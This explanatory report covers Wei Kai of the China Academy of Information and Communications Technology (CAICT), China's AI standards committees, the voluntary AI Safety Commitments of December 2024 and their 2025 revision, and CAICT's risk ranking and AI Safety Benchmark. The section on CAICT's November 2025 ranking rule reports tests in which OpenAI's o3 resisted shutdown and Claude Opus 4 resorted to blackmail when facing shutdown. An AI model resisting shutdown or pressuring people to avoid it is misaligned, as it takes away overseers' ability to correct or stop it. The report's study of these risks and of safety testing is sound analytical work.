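# Wei Kai of CAICT and China's AI safety commitments and standards

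## Wei Kai's post and the bodies that write China's voluntary AI rules

Wei Kai (魏凯) directs the artificial intelligence research institute of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT, 中国信通院), a think tank under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). CAICT drafts technical standards for AI, tests AI models and runs the secretariat of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China (AIIA), the industry body through which 17 Chinese companies signed AI Safety Commitments in December 2024. CAICT has no power to regulate. That power lies with government agencies, above all the Cyberspace Administration of China, which polices online content and services. Wei works on the voluntary side of Chinese AI governance, where a company can in principle decline to take part but often has good reasons to participate.

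### Wei's career

Wei's earlier documented work was on blockchain, the technology behind shared digital ledgers. In October 2017 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, held the first meeting of a focus group on such ledgers. An early ITU notice names Wei as the group's vice-chair and as leader of CAICT's blockchain research team. By August 2019 he was the group's chairman and also a rapporteur (the expert who leads work on one assigned question) in an ITU study group, according to the title slide of his *ITU-T FG DLT outcomes and the way forward* (2019).

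A longer biography appears in the ITU's *Biographies* (2021). In May 2021 Wei was vice director of CAICT's Cloud and Big Data Institute, where he led a group that did research, consulting, standardization, testing and certification. His team had proposed a framework for assessing blockchain platforms. He had also founded, and was secretary general of, the Trusted Blockchain Initiatives, a network of 300 companies. CAICT now works in much the same way on AI. It helps write a standard, gathers companies in an alliance and tests their products.

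He had moved to AI by autumn 2024, when the Chinese *Foreign Affairs Journal* introduced him as director of CAICT's AI institute in his article *Enhancing AI Capacity Building to Ensure the World Benefits from Digital Dividends* (2024). These biographies don't date the appointment, so it could have happened at any point in a window of more than three years.

He has since held posts in both of the domestic bodies that matter most here. In June 2025, *Kai Wei*, a speaker page for the mobile-industry trade fair MWC Shanghai, listed him as head of both AIIA's "Overall Group" and the CAICT institute. He is also secretary-general of MIIT's AI standardization technical committee (MIIT/TC1). He reported on the committee's work on 31 December 2025, according to *MIIT/TC01 AI Convened Second Plenary Meeting of 2025* by SESEC, a European project that keeps a standards expert in China.

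Wei's current international standards role is at the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organization whose founders include Alibaba, Tencent and the mobile operators' association GSMA. The Cyberspace Administration announced a specialist AI committee at the conference's November 2024 meeting, as Jiang and Cao reported in *Wuzhen Summit* (2024). A list of the committee's leaders in China Daily (2025) includes Wei and executives from Alibaba, iFLYTEK and Sina Weibo, and the ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* gives his title there as vice chair. He leads the committee's standards programme with John Higgins, then chairman of the Global Digital Foundation. The member list that the World Internet Conference (2025) published is mostly Chinese, but it includes the American chipmaker AMD and the British Standards Institution. The programme produces studies and meetings, including a survey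 of AI standards worldwide, the World Internet Conference's *全球人工智能标准发展报告* (2025). In May 2026 Wei chaired a Beijing symposium on standards for responsible AI and presented the year's work agenda, as the World Internet Conference (2026) reported.

### How a think tank gains influence over companies

*Chinese AISI Counterparts*, an outside survey, covers Chinese institutions whose work resembles that of the American and British AI Safety Institutes, which the two governments founded in late 2023. It reports that CAICT has carried out third-party AI evaluations since 2018 and manages AIIA, which brings companies and universities together. The two bodies also share people. Naying Hu, for example, works in the safety and governance department of Wei's institute and heads the governance group of AIIA's safety committee, according to an AI Standards Hub profile.

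MIIT tied CAICT more closely to its own rule-making in 2024. On 1 July it published a plan for an AI standards committee, summarized in the China Communications Standards Association's newsletter, *信息传递* (2024). The plan placed the secretariat at CAICT and required CAICT to support it with facilities and money. Besides drafting standards, the committee was to work with alliances, large companies and local governments to get firms to adopt them. MIIT set up the committee that December. It was the ministry's first such body, according to Xinhua's *China establishes technical committee to further AI standardization* (2024). TechNode's *China’s Ministry of Industry and Information Technology establishes AI Standardization Technical Committee* (2024) reported that its 41 members included staff of Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. In this division of labour, MIIT approves industry standards,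 CAICT runs the office they pass through, and AIIA supplies the companies.

*Chinese AISI Counterparts* suggests that many companies join CAICT's evaluations because a good score helps them sell their products. For example, CCSA wrote a voluntary standard for how well organizations manage their databases and authorized CAICT's cloud institute, where Wei used to work, to assess them against it. An information company of the Shanghai Stock Exchange passed in the first batch at level four, and a CCSA official presented the certificate at an industry conference in July 2024. No law required the assessment, but a competitor without the certificate is now at a disadvantage with customers.

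Wei's AI institute has done something similar with embodied intelligence, meaning AI that controls robots and other physical machines. Six companies completed the institute's first round of tests, which covered nine real-world scenarios and seven types of robot body. SESEC reported that the tests built on an industry standard that MIIT's committee had finalized but not yet published.

Companies also apply to some government programmes through CAICT. In 2025, MIIT invited bids for a scheme to identify promising AI technologies and told applicants to register and file their materials on a system that CAICT hosts (*关于开展2025年人工智能产业及赋能新型工业化创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知*, 2025). This gives companies seeking the ministry's recognition a practical reason to deal with CAICT, but it is not evidence that CAICT picks the winners, since provincial authorities and central state-owned groups made the nominations. *Chinese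 AISI Counterparts* reasonably infers from CAICT's leading role in AIIA that CAICT "likely has a high degree of influence" over the industry.

### The kinds of rule a Chinese AI company meets

CAICT does not issue China's binding AI regulations. According to a law firm's digest, Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), interim measures on AI services that imitate human interaction took effect in July 2026. That month, the Cyberspace Administration also announced that it had acted against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information in the first phase of a campaign against abuses of AI. China still had no general AI law, though the state planning agency said it was speeding up work on one.

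National standards apply across industries. Some are compulsory, but most are recommendations. MIIT, the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies set the overall plan for AI standards in MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), and technical committees under the Standardization Administration of China draft the standards. The main committee for AI in general is SC42, a subcommittee of the national information technology committee, TC28. CAICT participates in this system, where it has a rival in the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI). One of CESI's vice presidents is TC28's secretary-general, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC 28 Announces New Term at 2026 First Standards Week*. In June 2026, CAICT's experts were among more than 70 people who reviewed a national scheme for grading the intelligence of phones, smart glasses and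 other devices, according to SESEC's *Summary of China’s SAC/TC28 Standards Week of 2026* (2026). MIIT is also involved in this system, since one of its vice ministers chairs TC28.

Industry standards, which SESEC calls "sector standards", rank below national ones and cover a single ministry's field. MIIT's committee writes them for AI, and CAICT is central to that work. Their reach is limited: the market regulator's rules for industry standards in its own field, for example, bar new ones where a recommended national standard already exists and forbid using them to impose licences or approvals. SESEC expects some competition between MIIT's new committee and SC42, which had developed more than 80 national and industry standards by mid-2025.

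Associations and alliances can write their own standards, which often serve as a trial run. CCSA has had an AI committee, TC602, since March 2018. According to a July 2025 SESEC report, TC602 does the early research, while MIIT's committee drafts and revises the industry standards. SESEC's *AIIA Partners with MIIT/TC01 and CCSA/TC602 to Advance AI Standardization* reports that the two committees and AIIA agreed in April 2026 to link their work from end to end. Under the agreement, TC602 collects early proposals, and the mature ones become either MIIT industry standards or CCSA association standards. An idea that starts among AIIA's members can therefore become an official standard, with CAICT staff involved at most stages.

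Voluntary pledges such as the AI Safety Commitments are the loosest kind of rule. A company signs a general promise that is not backed by a numbered standard or binding enforcement.

### TC260, its framework and the word *anquan*

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so translators have to choose. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, calls its best-known AI document the "AI Safety Governance Framework" in English, while the English version of Wei's 2024 article calls it the "Framework for AI Security Governance". *Chinese AISI Counterparts* often uses "safety/security" to avoid the choice. A Chinese standard on "AI *anquan*" may therefore deal with stolen data or network attacks and have little to do with how a model behaves.

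TC260 is part of the national standards system and draws on a different group of drafters from MIIT's committee. TC260's draft guide to the safe use of AI, *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), lists CESI first among its drafting bodies, followed by others including the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology support centre, Huawei and Alibaba Cloud. CAICT is not named, though the list is open-ended. One guide cannot establish that CAICT has no part in TC260's work, but it fits the general picture that CAICT works mainly through MIIT.

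TC260 published version 1.0 of the framework in September 2024. The voluntary document classifies AI risks and sets out ways to manage them. These risks include bias, misinformation, easier access to biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct it. TC260 has since revised the framework, reaching version 3.0 in September 2026.

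The framework has no legal force of its own, so its effect depends partly on the standards that follow from it. In January 2025 TC260 circulated a draft map of 24 current and future AI standards, with plans for new ones on loss of control, agent safety and risk assessment. The plans included a guide to building "guardrails" against loss of control, but it was unclear whether anyone had started writing it, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. Concordia AI, an AI safety organization, has worked with CAICT to collect examples of good practice.

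Such concerns can also be left out when a document is turned into a formal standard. An early draft of TC260's technical document on generative AI services mentioned long-term risks such as deception by AI systems and the production of biological weapons. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* points out that when TC260 began to turn the document into a national standard, it left those risks out of the first draft.

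### MIIT's safety standards plan

MIIT's committee has a working group on safety and governance. On 27 March 2025, the committee released a draft guide to the standards it planned to write. The safety part covered governance capabilities, infrastructure, cybersecurity, data, algorithms and models, applications, and the use of AI for security purposes. Much of that is ordinary information security, but Concordia AI identified a smaller group of planned standards relevant to the risks of the most advanced models. These cover interpretability (understanding why a model produces what it does), risk classification, the safety of AI agents, and risk governance. The committee meant to complete its standards in two to three years, between March 2027 and March 2028. Concordia AI called the plan "a promising signal of commitment to implementation", but noted that industry standards rank below national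 ones.

At the end of 2025, Wei reported that the committee had more than 800 member organizations and 52 standards awaiting the ministry's approval. At AIIA's plenary meeting on 9 April 2026, he reported over 1,000 members, 23 published industry standards and another 261 in early research or proposed as formal projects. He named safety governance as one of the committee's main areas, along with embodied intelligence, evaluating large models and defining the AI industry's boundaries.

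It is harder to establish how much of this output concerns safety. In its account of the meeting, SESEC highlights China's first industry standard on embodied intelligence and mentions approved standards that define the AI industry and classify its companies, but it identifies no safety standard among the 23. GMT8 Press' *The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology publicly solicits opinions* (2025) reports that MIIT asked for comments on 325 planned industry standards in November 2025. One relevant proposal, named in the headline, would set technical requirements for sharing intelligence about AI security threats, so it concerns *anquan* mainly in the sense of security. None of the standards named in these reports matches the four topics that Concordia AI singled out, although the committee has until at least March 2027 to produce them.

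## The December 2024 AI Safety Commitments and what followed

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the AI Safety Commitments, six voluntary pledges that CAICT drafted and issued through AIIA. Concordia AI described them as the strongest collective position that Chinese industry had yet taken on AI safety. CAICT has since asked the companies for details, published a summary of what they sent and issued a revised version of the commitments. Outsiders still disagree about whether the companies are keeping them.

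### Who signed and who did not

AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), an unofficial English copy in a database of AI policy documents, gives the signatories' registered names, some of which are hard to recognize. "DeepQuest" is DeepSeek, and "Shanghai Xiyu" is MiniMax. The large technology companies that signed are Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Volcano Engine, which is ByteDance's cloud business. Four start-ups that build large models also signed (01.AI, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu), as did four older AI companies (4Paradigm, iFlytek, Megvii and SenseTime). The other three signatories are China Mobile, China Telecom's AI subsidiary and the security company 360.

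Two leading developers, Moonshot and StepFun, are missing from the list of signatories. Moonshot was already near the front of the field. Scott Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, named it alongside DeepSeek as the maker of an open-source reasoning model that competed with OpenAI's o1. StepFun's absence doesn't seem to reflect indifference to AI safety among its leaders, since co-founder Zhu Yibo signed a July 2025 statement by Chinese and foreign scientists that called for red lines on AI behaviour (Concordia AI, *Special Edition*, 2025). ByteDance signed only through Volcano Engine, and the list does not show whether the pledges cover the rest of the group.

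### What each pledge would take to prove

The commitments set no deadlines, name no inspector, and do not specify what evidence a company must produce. However, the wording of each pledge suggests what an outsider would need to see.

Under the first pledge, which covers organization, a company appoints someone to lead AI safety, sets up a team to assess risks and manages those risks from development through deployment. It also defines "realistic safety risk baselines" and takes appropriate precautions when it releases a model as open source. To prove it had done this, the company would have to name the person in charge, publish the baselines and point to a decision that they changed, such as a delayed release. The baselines are the weak point because each company sets its own. The Chinese wording in the text CAICT published in July 2025 is closer to "baselines that fit actual needs", so a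 company could choose ones it already meets.

Under the second pledge, companies have specialists red-team a model (try to make it behave harmfully) before each release or update. For large models, they give priority to testing general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, along with performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. To prove it had kept the pledge, a company would need dated test reports for every release, showing what the testers tried, how often they succeeded and what the company then fixed. The pledge allows a company to use its own staff as testers, publish no results and release a model that failed. The five named fields are all ordinary commercial uses, and the pledge does not mention weapons or cyberattacks.

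The third commitment is on data security. Companies promise to look for data poisoning, in which someone plants corrupted material in a model's training data. They also promise to encrypt customers' data, control who can see it and stop models from leaking it. An auditor would want the written policy, records of poisoning incidents, access logs and the results of attempts to extract private data from the model. This pledge is one of the easier ones to audit because much of it is conventional information security.

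The fourth pledge covers the software and hardware on which AI systems run. It calls for regular penetration tests (authorized attempts to break in), emergency procedures, clear responsibilities and improvements after an incident. A company could show its test reports, how long it took to fix each flaw and what it changed after a real failure. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a research report on AI safety governance, describes a Tencent tool that checks 30 kinds of AI component for vulnerabilities. It also describes code audits and penetration tests that iFlytek ran on its training platform and model interfaces, but doesn't give the number of flaws iFlytek found or fixed.

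The fifth pledge, on transparency, is the easiest to check from outside. Companies promise to disclose their safety measures and to tell the public about a model's capabilities, suitable uses, limits and risks, and anyone can look for this information in the documents that accompany the model. The standard is low, however, because a company may disclose risks through a service agreement, where a general warning might be enough.

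The sixth pledge is to advance research on frontier safety and share the findings. It names bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and embodied intelligence as possible subjects, which is the closest the 2024 text comes to addressing loss of control. Published studies detailed enough for others to repeat would be good evidence of compliance. But the pledge sets no minimum, so one modest paper could arguably satisfy it.

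### The comparison with Seoul

The Seoul Commitments of May 2024 deal with severe risks from the most capable general-purpose models. Under the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a company first sets thresholds, the points at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. It then monitors how close its models come to those thresholds, explains which safeguards will keep the risk below them, and writes down in advance what it will do if a model reaches one. The company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard is sufficient. Signatories were to publish all this in a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025.

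The Chinese pledges have no equivalent sequence. Their "safety risk baselines" are the closest thing to thresholds, but the text does not describe what a company must do when a model falls short of them. Seoul's signatories also choose their own thresholds, so the two sets of promises are equally voluntary in that respect. But a Seoul signatory has to state publicly in advance the conditions under which it would stop.

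The Chinese text is more detailed than the Seoul commitments on data, infrastructure and open-source releases. Seoul's security promises are largely about preventing the theft of unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Theft is a smaller concern for a company such as DeepSeek, which publishes its weights. Precautions before release matter more there, because the company cannot recall a model once others have downloaded it.

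Even so, the Chinese commitments closely resemble the Seoul ones. Seoul's signatories promise to report their models' "capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", while the Chinese companies promise information about "capabilities, applicable fields, and limitations". Both texts also end their research promises with a pledge to use AI to address society's greatest challenges. Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, concluded that the Seoul commitments had directly inspired the Chinese text. In his view, China often launches a domestic version of an idea before joining the international one, because policies with Chinese roots have more lasting legitimacy at home. His example was the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China announced two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in November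 2023.

Singer explains the missing thresholds in economic terms. China's government wants AI to boost growth, and after its crackdown on technology companies during the COVID years, it also wants to show that it is not overregulating, so red lines could look too restrictive. This is plausible, but Singer offers it only as a possibility and cites no account from the drafters.

He also argues that Chinese pledges can matter more than their voluntary status suggests. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations and produced an Industry Self-Discipline Joint Pledge. According to Singer, this work became the foundation for China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If the 2024 pledges follow the same course, their vague wording could eventually become legal duties. However, this is only one precedent, and it concerned products already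 in wide use, while some of the risks in the sixth pledge have largely not yet occurred.

Sources differ on how many Chinese companies signed the Seoul commitments because more joined after the summit. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original 16 signatories in May 2024, so Singer's count of one was correct when he published it on 28 January 2025. MLex (2025) reported from an updated list that MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic AI. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page confirms an addition on that date. Concordia AI's later count of three is therefore also correct, and CAICT's total of 20 signatories for September 2025 matches the original 16 plus these four. All three Chinese companies had also signed the domestic pledges.

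### From the March request to the July disclosures

Within weeks of the commitments, CAICT asked signatories to send details by 15 March 2025, including how they organized their safety teams and which datasets they used for safety evaluations, so that it could compile good practices for the industry. According to Concordia AI, it also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk and referred them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Both documents tie safeguards to thresholds for a model's dangerous capabilities, which the commitments themselves do not include.

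The results appeared in July 2025 on a website that CAICT and AIIA launched for the commitments. CAICT reports that 18 companies disclosed 43 practices across the six pledges, covering team structures, risk management plans, baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response. The site also listed five new signatories: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. That brought the total to 22. None of the five is known mainly for building frontier models, and Moonshot and StepFun were still absent.

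If each of the 18 companies had reported one practice for each pledge, the site would have 108 entries rather than 43. Concordia AI describes the 43 items as brief summaries of common practices and found them "relatively generic", with little insight into individual companies. The site is therefore more useful as a catalogue of what a responsible company might do than as a record of what each signatory has done. Assuming that only signatories reported, four of the 22 were not among the 18.

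### The Commitments Framework of July 2025

In June 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the upcoming World AI Conference in Shanghai an early test of whether China's new safety network, CnAISDA, would lead to concrete commitments. On 26 July, at a conference session that CnAISDA hosted, CAICT's president Yu Xiaohui launched the Commitments Framework with representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and another government-affiliated think tank, the China Center for Information Industry Development. In its notice of the launch, CAICT promised to work with signatory companies to put the framework into practice through disclosure and "test verification".

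The first five pledges are essentially the same as in 2024. English readers may get a different impression because the official translation now has "security and safety" in many places where the earlier one had only "safety", though the Chinese word in both titles is *anquan*.

The sixth pledge changed more. In the 2024 version, companies promised to assess bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and embodied intelligence. The new version replaces all of that with a promise to study how people might abuse AI in frontier fields and to prevent its misuse in high-risk scenarios. The emphasis has therefore moved from systems that behave in unintended ways to people who use them for harm. At the same session, Yu warned about the misuse of AI in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which may indicate what CAICT has in mind. The text does not define the high-risk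 scenarios, so a company could interpret them narrowly.

A new seventh pledge, on international cooperation, commits companies to join global discussions on AI safety and share their experience of identifying, assessing and reducing risks. They also promise public education and skills training to narrow the gap between people who can use AI and those who can't. Attending a conference would show some compliance with the commitment to international cooperation, but sharing test methods or incident reports with foreign developers would be much stronger evidence.

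It is also less clear who made the 2025 commitments. Companies signed the 2024 text, but the 2025 text is in the name of CnAISDA's members. CnAISDA's founders are universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks, yet many of the duties in the text make sense only for a company that builds or sells AI. CAICT's notice does not list any companies that had accepted the new version.

### New pledges in 2026 and Wei's silence

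In January 2026 CAICT still gave the number of signatories to the 2024 commitments as 22, and no later total is known. It gave no separate count for the Framework.

Companies have also signed narrower pledges on AI agents, the subject that the Framework dropped. Thirteen Chinese companies signed agent safety commitments led by AIIA, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. In July 2026, Tencent, Baidu, Meituan and 28 other companies signed a self-discipline pact on how agents handle personal information, according to 雷峰网's *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 31家企业共促AI生态规范* (2026). The pact covers privacy, a more immediate commercial problem than loss of control.

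Wei is not known to have commented publicly on either the launch of the commitments or the follow-up. Yu spoke for CAICT in Shanghai, and the January 2026 report is an institutional publication with no named author. Wei is close to the work, and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) reports that CnAISDA's website lists him among its leaders. In September 2026 he led a visit to the cybersecurity company AsiaInfo Security, where the two sides discussed safety governance, among other subjects. The summary carried by Jiemian News (2026) doesn't mention the commitments, and AsiaInfo is not one of the 22 known signatories. CAICT's published views on compliance therefore cannot simply be credited to Wei.

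### The dispute over compliance

AI Frontiers objects that DeepSeek and other important companies were "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments" in July 2025, and that none of the Chinese companies that signed pledges at Seoul had fulfilled them. It adds that compliance with the Seoul pledges is patchy worldwide.

The reply to the first criticism is that there was no second round. On this view, the July text was a plan for AIIA's future work, so companies could not yet have signed it. The reply also holds that DeepSeek and others had just reported how they were carrying out the original pledges.

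The rejoinder is right that DeepSeek's absence proves little. Research institutions launched the Framework, and CAICT published no list of companies that signed it. Concordia AI found the five newcomers listed on the commitments website with the original 17 signatories, which include DeepSeek. Nothing in this record shows that DeepSeek refused to sign or withdrew. But "work plan" is a poor description of the text, which contains seven pledges and describes itself as a code of conduct. The plan for future work is in CAICT's accompanying notice.

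The claim that companies had already reported is true of 18 of them, but CAICT's report does not name them, so it cannot confirm that DeepSeek was one. The report describes safety measures at Alibaba, Tencent, iFlytek and China Mobile, but mentions DeepSeek only as a model that other organizations install and use. A company that reported has shown only that it described a practice to CAICT, not that it follows the practice consistently.

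The criticism about Seoul needs a qualification in Zhipu's case. In a late-2025 comparison of eight developers, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, listed the company (by then called Z.ai) as having published a safety framework and begun to implement it, which falls short of full compliance. MiniMax and 01.AI, which the comparison did not cover, joined three days before the Paris summit and had almost no time to meet the original deadline. That does not explain why AI Frontiers still found their pledges unmet months later. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed at Seoul, so they cannot have broken promises made there.

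Western companies have published more, though their frameworks also have gaps. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with fuller frameworks, but finds that some still lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules about who decides. Outsiders can still compare those documents with the companies' later conduct, which is much harder to do with the generic summaries on CAICT's website.

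CAICT's January 2026 report proposes that the industry use tests, controlled trials and cooperation with third parties to check whether companies' disclosures are true and their measures effective. The report presents this as future work, six months after the launch notice promised verification.

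## How CAICT ranks AI risks and tests models

If CAICT starts checking companies' disclosures, as it proposed in January 2026, it will draw on methods it has developed since 2021. These are a way of ranking AI risks and a recurring safety test for large models, the AI Safety Benchmark. Both have so far focused on harms that already occur. Loss of control ranks lower, and CAICT has published few results on it.

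### From principles to a four-step method

In July 2021, CAICT and JD Explore Academy, a research arm of the online retailer JD.com, published a white paper on trustworthy AI. It listed five qualities: reliability and controllability, transparency and explainability, privacy protection, clear responsibility, and diversity and inclusion. CAICT also warned then about opaque algorithms, discrimination, privacy leaks and the difficulty of deciding who is liable. An AI safety framework followed in 2022, and CAICT counts it among the foundations of its later reports.

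Wei's institute turned these principles into a four-step procedure for companies: system governance, risk identification, risk assessment and risk response. The procedure is set out in *人工智能风险治理报告*, a report on AI risk governance that appeared in December 2024, the same month as the AI Safety Commitments. The report's cover credits the institute, not Wei personally.

Suppose a bank worries that its customer-service chatbot will reveal private data. Under system governance, the bank sets up a team of legal and technical staff, writes an emergency plan and agrees with the model's supplier on how to divide responsibility. To identify the risk, the team checks whether the training data contains unauthorized personal information and whether people are typing confidential material into the chatbot. It also asks a red team to attack the system.

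In the assessment step, the bank estimates how likely a leak is and how much damage it would do through lost money, harm to the bank's reputation, compensation and legal penalties. It then compares this risk with the level it is willing to accept. A risk far above that level gets high priority, one roughly equal gets medium priority, and one far below gets low priority. The response could include cleaning the training data, filtering the chatbot's answers and buying insurance. Finally, the bank measures the remaining risk and decides whether the chatbot is fit to launch.

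The institute recommends that a company delay or cancel deployment when a high-priority risk would have a large effect and the company cannot reduce it soon. The AI Safety Commitments, which companies signed that month, contain no such promise. But each company sets its own level of acceptable risk, as it does with the baselines in the commitments, and the institute lets that level depend partly on the company's technology and resources.

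### The ranking rule of November 2025

CAICT published two reports with similar titles within about two months. The first, from 24 November 2025, contains a new ranking rule and the results of a test of coding models. ChinAI, a newsletter in which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding translates Chinese writing on AI, calls it the "AI Safety/Security Research Report". The second is the governance report of January 2026, which has "2025" in its title. It sets out how companies should manage AI from development to everyday use and does not contain the ranking rule.

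According to ChinAI, which worked from a slide version, the January report has four authors with affiliations at CAICT, AIIA, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security. ChinAI does not name them.

Under the November rule, CAICT ranks a risk by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. According to Concordia AI's summary in *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT gives top priority to severe, likely harms that current systems already cause, but names no specific examples. It gives medium priority to data leaks from chatbots in certain industries, because the harm is relatively low but the likelihood and maturity are high.

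CAICT gives medium-low priority to loss of control and self-awareness in artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people at most kinds of tasks. It accepts that the harm would be very severe, but thinks it is unlikely in the near term and that the technology is immature. It still recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

The best argument for this order is that safety teams have limited money and staff. Data leaks happen now, and a team can measure them and knows several ways to reduce them. Few companies could say what an equivalent programme against loss of control would involve. The December 2024 report makes the same point about scarce resources and treats priorities as temporary, since a low-priority risk can become a high-priority one when circumstances change.

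The main objection is that a small chance of a very large harm can outweigh a certain but modest one. Suppose, for illustration, that a leak is certain and does one unit of harm, while loss of control has a 1% chance of happening and would do 1,000 units. The expected harm from loss of control is then ten units, ten times that of the leak. Anyone who ranks loss of control lower needs a reason to think its probability is small enough to offset its severity. Concordia AI's summary includes no estimate of that probability.

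The rule also seems to count the technology's immaturity twice. CAICT scores maturity separately, but immaturity is already a large part of the reason for thinking that loss of control is unlikely soon. Safeguards can also take years to develop, so a risk that moves up the list only when it is close may get attention too late.

CAICT's January 2026 report contains evidence that complicates the ranking. It cites an experiment by Palisade Research, an American AI safety group, in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted being shut down in 7 of 100 runs. It also cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 84% of runs when it faced shutdown. The results show that testers can already measure some of the relevant behaviour, but because researchers had contrived these situations, it remains unproven that either model could escape human control in practice.

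The same report acknowledges that companies find it hard to calculate how likely someone is to use AI for biological or chemical weapons. A rule based on likelihood therefore gives little guidance on such a risk.

Ranking by near-term likelihood is reasonable for a bank deciding what to fix this year. It is less suitable for a national testing body or a developer of the most advanced models, because they are among the few organizations that could prepare for the rarer risks. CAICT's order is also not a settled Chinese view. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern about loss of control in a roadmap from the country's most influential AI standards body.

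### What the AI Safety Benchmark measures

CAICT launched the AI Safety Benchmark through AIIA in April 2024. Testers give a model a large set of prompts, including some designed to defeat its safeguards, and record how often it produces harmful or false answers. In December 2024 Wei's institute said the collection had more than 500,000 test inputs on content safety. By January 2026 CAICT was reporting over a million test items covering more than 30 types of risk. It also reported more than 30 partner organizations.

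It groups the risks under three headings: bottom lines and red lines, data security, and social ethics. Wei presented the benchmark at a forum in Shanghai on 5 July 2024. According to Concordia AI, which hosted the forum, he discussed how poorly people understand the performance of fast-changing models and stressed the benchmark's role in assessing red lines and social ethics.

CAICT's January 2026 report uses "red lines" largely for compliance. This can mislead foreign readers, because scientists who call for red lines usually mean dangerous behaviour that no AI system should ever show, such as copying itself without permission. CAICT wrote in its November report that Chinese tests focus on domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign tests emphasize frontier risks and malicious intentions. However, the first round of testing in 2024 also had categories for a model's appeals for power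 and its hostility to humanity.

Later rounds of testing were narrower. In the last quarter of 2024, CAICT tested how well seven language models and nine multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, resisted attempts to get around their safeguards. The next results, published on 8 May 2025, covered only hallucination, in which a model presents false information as fact. All 15 models in one set of results hallucinated more than 10% of the time. CAICT's January 2026 report gives hallucination rates above 10% for language models and above 30% for multimodal ones.

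In mid-2025 Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter compared three Chinese safety benchmarks and found that CAICT's was clearly the most regularly updated, but that its scope was shrinking. Ding later withdrew part of that criticism because he had missed the tests of coding models.

Some of the other published figures are hard to interpret. CAICT reported that harmful answers from one Chinese reasoning model rose by 200% when testers tried to induce them. Without the starting rate, that could mean a rise from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%. A joint test with Ant Group was more specific, finding that 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories. Naming the model was unusual, since CAICT does not normally attribute scores to companies.

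Companies volunteer for the tests. For the first batch of 2026, CAICT invited them to register, scheduled the evaluations for June and July, and promised to issue certificates and publish the results. The certificate is probably one reason they volunteer, as with CAICT's database assessments.

### Wei's case for third-party testers

At the same Shanghai forum, Wei argued that third-party testers act as a bridge and provide a public good that can lower companies' safety costs. Concordia AI's paraphrase of his remarks doesn't give his full reasoning, but part of it can be inferred. A test set of a million items is expensive to build, and it would be wasteful for every developer to build its own. A common test also makes results comparable. CAICT complained in its January 2026 report that results from different institutions are not comparable and that companies vary widely in their ability to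 test themselves.

Economists, however, use "public good" for something that everyone can benefit from, even without paying for it. CAICT's benchmark only partly fits that definition. The company gets a certificate and a private assessment of its model's weaknesses, while customers and researchers mostly see anonymized results. At the same forum, Singapore's chief AI officer, Ruimin He, described how his country had shared an open-source testing toolkit with industry, which is closer to the economists' definition. CAICT has a reason to keep some test questions secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass, but that doesn't explain why it withholds the names that go with the scores.

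CAICT's roles in AIIA and in standards give it a reason not to embarrass the companies it tests, and it needs them to keep volunteering for tests. Its January 2026 report thanks Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, among others, for guidance and support. Anonymity probably brings in companies that would refuse a public ranking, but it also removes much of the pressure a bad score would create.

None of this shows that CAICT softens its findings, and the coding results suggest that it will publish unflattering ones. But outsiders cannot check the scores. Wei's argument would be much stronger if CAICT named the models or let a second institution repeat a sample of the tests.

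### The test of 15 coding models

CAICT first released test results for 15 open-source coding models in July 2025 and published them in full that November. Nine of the models came from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu's GLM family and two from DeepSeek. The testers looked for malfunctions, such as faulty code, and for misuse, such as help with writing malicious software. The tests covered turning a written request into code, rewriting existing code and explaining code in words.

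CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. The summaries by ChinAI and Concordia AI do not give the cut-offs between these grades. ChinAI reports that CAICT anonymized most of its results.

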